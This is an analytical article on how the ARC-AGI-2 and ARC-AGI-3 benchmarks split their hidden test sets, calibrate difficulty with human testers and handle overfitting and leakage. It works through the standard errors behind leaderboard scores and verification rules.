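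## How ARC-AGI-2 changed the test sets, and what secrecy does not prevent

ARC-AGI-2 kept the first version's grid format but came with new hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The Foundation designed these sets to fix specific faults in the old ones. Contestants had received thousands of scores on the same private tasks, brute-force programs could solve about half of them, and the public and hidden sets were not equally hard.

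### Separate tasks for live scores and final rankings

The ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 private tasks for the scores that teams saw while they worked and for the final ranking. Over the years, teams received about 10,000 of these scores. Reusing tasks like this can distort a ranking even if nobody learns from the feedback.

Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a program, which all have a true success rate of 30% but get lucky on different tasks. On 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points. The best of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best version would score about 42%, and 12 points of that would be luck. Its expected score on new tasks would still be 30%.

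In real contests, versions of one program mostly solve the same tasks, so luck helps them less than in the example. But contestants use each score to decide what to change next, which can help them more than luck would. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) discusses ARC's 10,000 scores and cites a result by Blum and Hardt that developers who adapt in this way can overfit a hidden test set without seeing it.

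For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers separated the tasks used for feedback from those used for the final ranking. Each Kaggle entry attempts all 240 hidden tasks, but during the contest the team sees only its score on the semi-private ones. The private tasks decide the ranking after the contest closes. This separation matters far more than the 20 extra tasks, since even on a set of 120, the luckiest of 100 versions would average about 41%.

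Score leakage now affects the semi-private set instead. Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries in 2025, so entrants may have received more scores on the semi-private tasks in one contest than they had on the old private tasks in four. If the private tasks carry over to the next year, a little information about them still leaks each time a contest closes. ARC Prize kept the same scoring arrangement in 2026 but does not appear to have said whether it replaced any tasks. Cioppa and colleagues recommend that organisers rotate tasks, moving private ones into the live set after a while and eventually publishing them.

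There is slight evidence that tuning to the live scores did little harm in 2025. ARC Prize (2025) lists third-placed MindsAI at 12.64% on the private set, but also mentions a score of 15.42% without naming the set. If 15.42% was the live score, the team scored 2.8 points lower on the private tasks, well under the standard error of about 4.5 points for such a difference. The winning team's scores are harder to compare because NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the team, calls 24.03% the public leaderboard score, while Chollet and colleagues call it the private score.

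### Rules that are harder to search for

Brute-force programs had together solved 49% of the private set in 2020, so the designers of ARC-AGI-2 looked for puzzles that combine several rules. Chollet and colleagues describe four kinds of combination, with a public example of each:

- Several rules apply at once. The solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.
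- Each step depends on the last. The solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went.
- A detail decides how the rule applies. The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline determines which side.
- The puzzle defines its own symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key, giving the colour for every shape with the same number of holes.

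Blind search takes much more compute when rules are longer, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences to try. The designers also compared the tasks by eye and removed overlaps where they judged that one program would probably solve two tasks.

Systems that had done well on the first version scored almost nothing on the second. These are semi-private scores from May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
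|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| icecuber, 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. On 120 tasks, o3's score of 3% means it solved three or four, so readers can't use the last column to rank these systems.

Search still solves some of the new puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. It improves candidate programs by trial and error, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. The best single entry in 2020 scored 20%, which is a better comparison than that year's 49%, because the 49% pools every team's successes. The new puzzles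 have probably made search less effective, but the difference between 13.33% and 20% is modest, and the two scores come from different sets and methods.

### Matching the sets by human testing

To make the sets equally hard, the Foundation tested the candidate tasks on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts were correct. A task qualified if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two tries. The Foundation then sorted the tasks into public evaluation, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

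The data can't establish a match that close. About nine people attempted each task, which gives roughly 1,100 attempts per set of 120. Even if every attempt were independent, the difference between two sets' averages would have a standard error of about 2 points. Two sets that matched in testing could therefore differ by 3 or 4 points in their actual difficulty for people. The calibration is still a great improvement on ARC-AGI-1, whose sets nobody had calibrated.

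*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that the leaderboard's 100% for humans is easy to misread. It means that at least two people solved each task, and no one is known to have solved them all. From the published chart, the post estimates that the average tester solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks. It adds that some very hard tasks could have qualified by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is about a 26% chance that two or more succeed.

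The post also criticises the payment scheme. People who earn $5 per solution in a fixed time do best by skipping anything difficult, so the accuracy figures may partly reflect how often people skipped hard tasks. The Foundation later saw this behaviour in its tests for ARC-AGI-3 and excluded those sessions. The post's suspicion that some tasks have several defensible answers now looks less serious. The post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, but GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8%. Unless the model had seen the answers, few of the semi-private tasks can be ambiguous.

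The bigger problem is that sets can be equally hard for people but not for AI. The Foundation preferentially put newly written tasks into the hidden sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public. Testers in San Diego were presumably seeing both kinds for the first time, but a language model may have been trained on the older tasks and so could do better on the public set.

### The 3-point rule and the narrowing gap

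ARC Prize relies on the matching when it verifies open-source submissions. Under its current policy, it accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. The limit for ARC-AGI-1 is 10 points, as it was in 2024.

A three-point limit on the difference between scores is too strict for sets of this size. For a system that solves half of such tasks, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two independent sets of 120 is √(0.25/120 + 0.25/120), or about 6.5 points. Its scores would differ by more than three points most of the time, even if it had never seen a public task.

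| True success rate on both sets | Standard error of the difference | Chance of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 points | about 65% |
| 75% | 5.6 points | about 60% |
| 95% | 2.8 points | about 30% |

Careful matching could reduce these figures somewhat, but only if AI systems tend to fail on the same tasks as people. Otherwise, a strictly applied rule would mostly reject sound results. With 120 tasks, a looser limit would miss a good deal of real overfitting, so a rule could be both strict and fair only if the sets were larger.

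ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the public tasks, because those are the most likely to be in training data. If the semi-private score catches up over time, ARC Prize's policy is to treat this as a possible sign that the hidden tasks are leaking or that developers have overfitted to them.

Ordinary progress has the same effect. If a model fails 20% of the public tasks and 30% of the semi-private ones, the gap is 10 points. A successor that makes a fifth as many mistakes on each set fails 4% and 6%, so the gap shrinks to 2 points without any leak. For ARC-AGI-2, a shrinking gap is even less useful as a sign of a leak, because the Foundation built those sets to have almost no gap.

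Comparing semi-private and private scores would be more informative, since only the semi-private tasks have been sent to outside companies. Kaggle entries already run on both sets. If an offline program built on a downloadable model scored much higher on the semi-private tasks, the model might have been trained on leaked tasks, although tuning to the live leaderboard would have to be ruled out first. Commercial models can't be compared this way because the private tasks would have to leave the offline machines.

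### From 24% to 91% in a year

No team came close to the 85% target in the first ARC-AGI-2 contest, in 2025. NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won with 24.03% on the private set. The ARChitects scored 16.53%, MindsAI scored 12.64%, and every other team scored below 7%.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen earned that score on hidden tasks.

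A rise of 67 points is far too large to be chance. A leak is also unlikely, because the private tasks had stayed on offline machines and teams saw no private scores until the contest closed. Even if the organisers reused the 2025 tasks, one batch of final scores could not have revealed most of the answers. Better methods, stronger downloadable models and more practice on similar puzzles are more likely explanations, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

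### Practice without a leak

Chollet and colleagues had raised the problem of practice in their January 2026 report on the 2025 contest. Part of their evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gives models each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6.

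The code is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC material. That material need not have included hidden tasks, because the public tasks use the same code. The remark is good evidence that Gemini recognised the format, but it doesn't show how many ARC puzzles the model was trained on or whether that training helped.

Chollet and colleagues believe that practice on puzzles resembling the hidden ones is helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even without a leak, but they can't measure how much it has raised scores.

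The contest offers some indirect evidence that practice matters, though the systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. NVARC trained a four-billion-parameter model heavily on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on private tasks, at a time when the much larger o3 had scored 3% on semi-private ones. CompressARC, a tiny network trained from scratch on each puzzle alone, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

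If they are right, matching the sets has made the problem worse. The Foundation wanted the public and hidden tasks to be alike so that a public score would predict a hidden one, but this similarity also makes practice on public tasks more useful for the hidden test.

### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation stopped trying to make the sets alike. It published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, 55 in the semi-private set and 55 in the private one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The hidden games also include some mechanics (rules for how a game responds to the player's moves) that the public games lack. If no public game had gravity, for instance, a team that practised only on those games would have to discover gravity during the test.

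The Foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

Early trials suggested that tuning to a few games carries over unevenly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers could not yet access. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

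A drawback of this design is that developers can learn little from the public games about how they will do on the hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that one successful entrant in the 2026 contest found that local checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The Foundation's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games "materially easier", whereas in its current policy the Foundation calls them harder and expects semi-private scores to be up to 15 points higher.

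The only available pair of scores fits the older description. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. One model's results on 25 games are too little evidence to confirm that description. The 15-point limit would also catch little here, since a system that scored 7.78% on the semi-private games could score anything from zero to 22% on the public ones and still pass.

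Scores rose within months despite the games' unfamiliar mechanics. The best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games at launch in March 2026, and by September ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the standard harness. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%.

Developers can't copy a hidden mechanic, but they can generate huge numbers of games with their own mechanics, some of which may resemble the hidden ones by chance. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep it off the official leaderboard by refusing harnesses written specially for ARC-AGI-3. It has no similar control over what a company trains its model on before the test.
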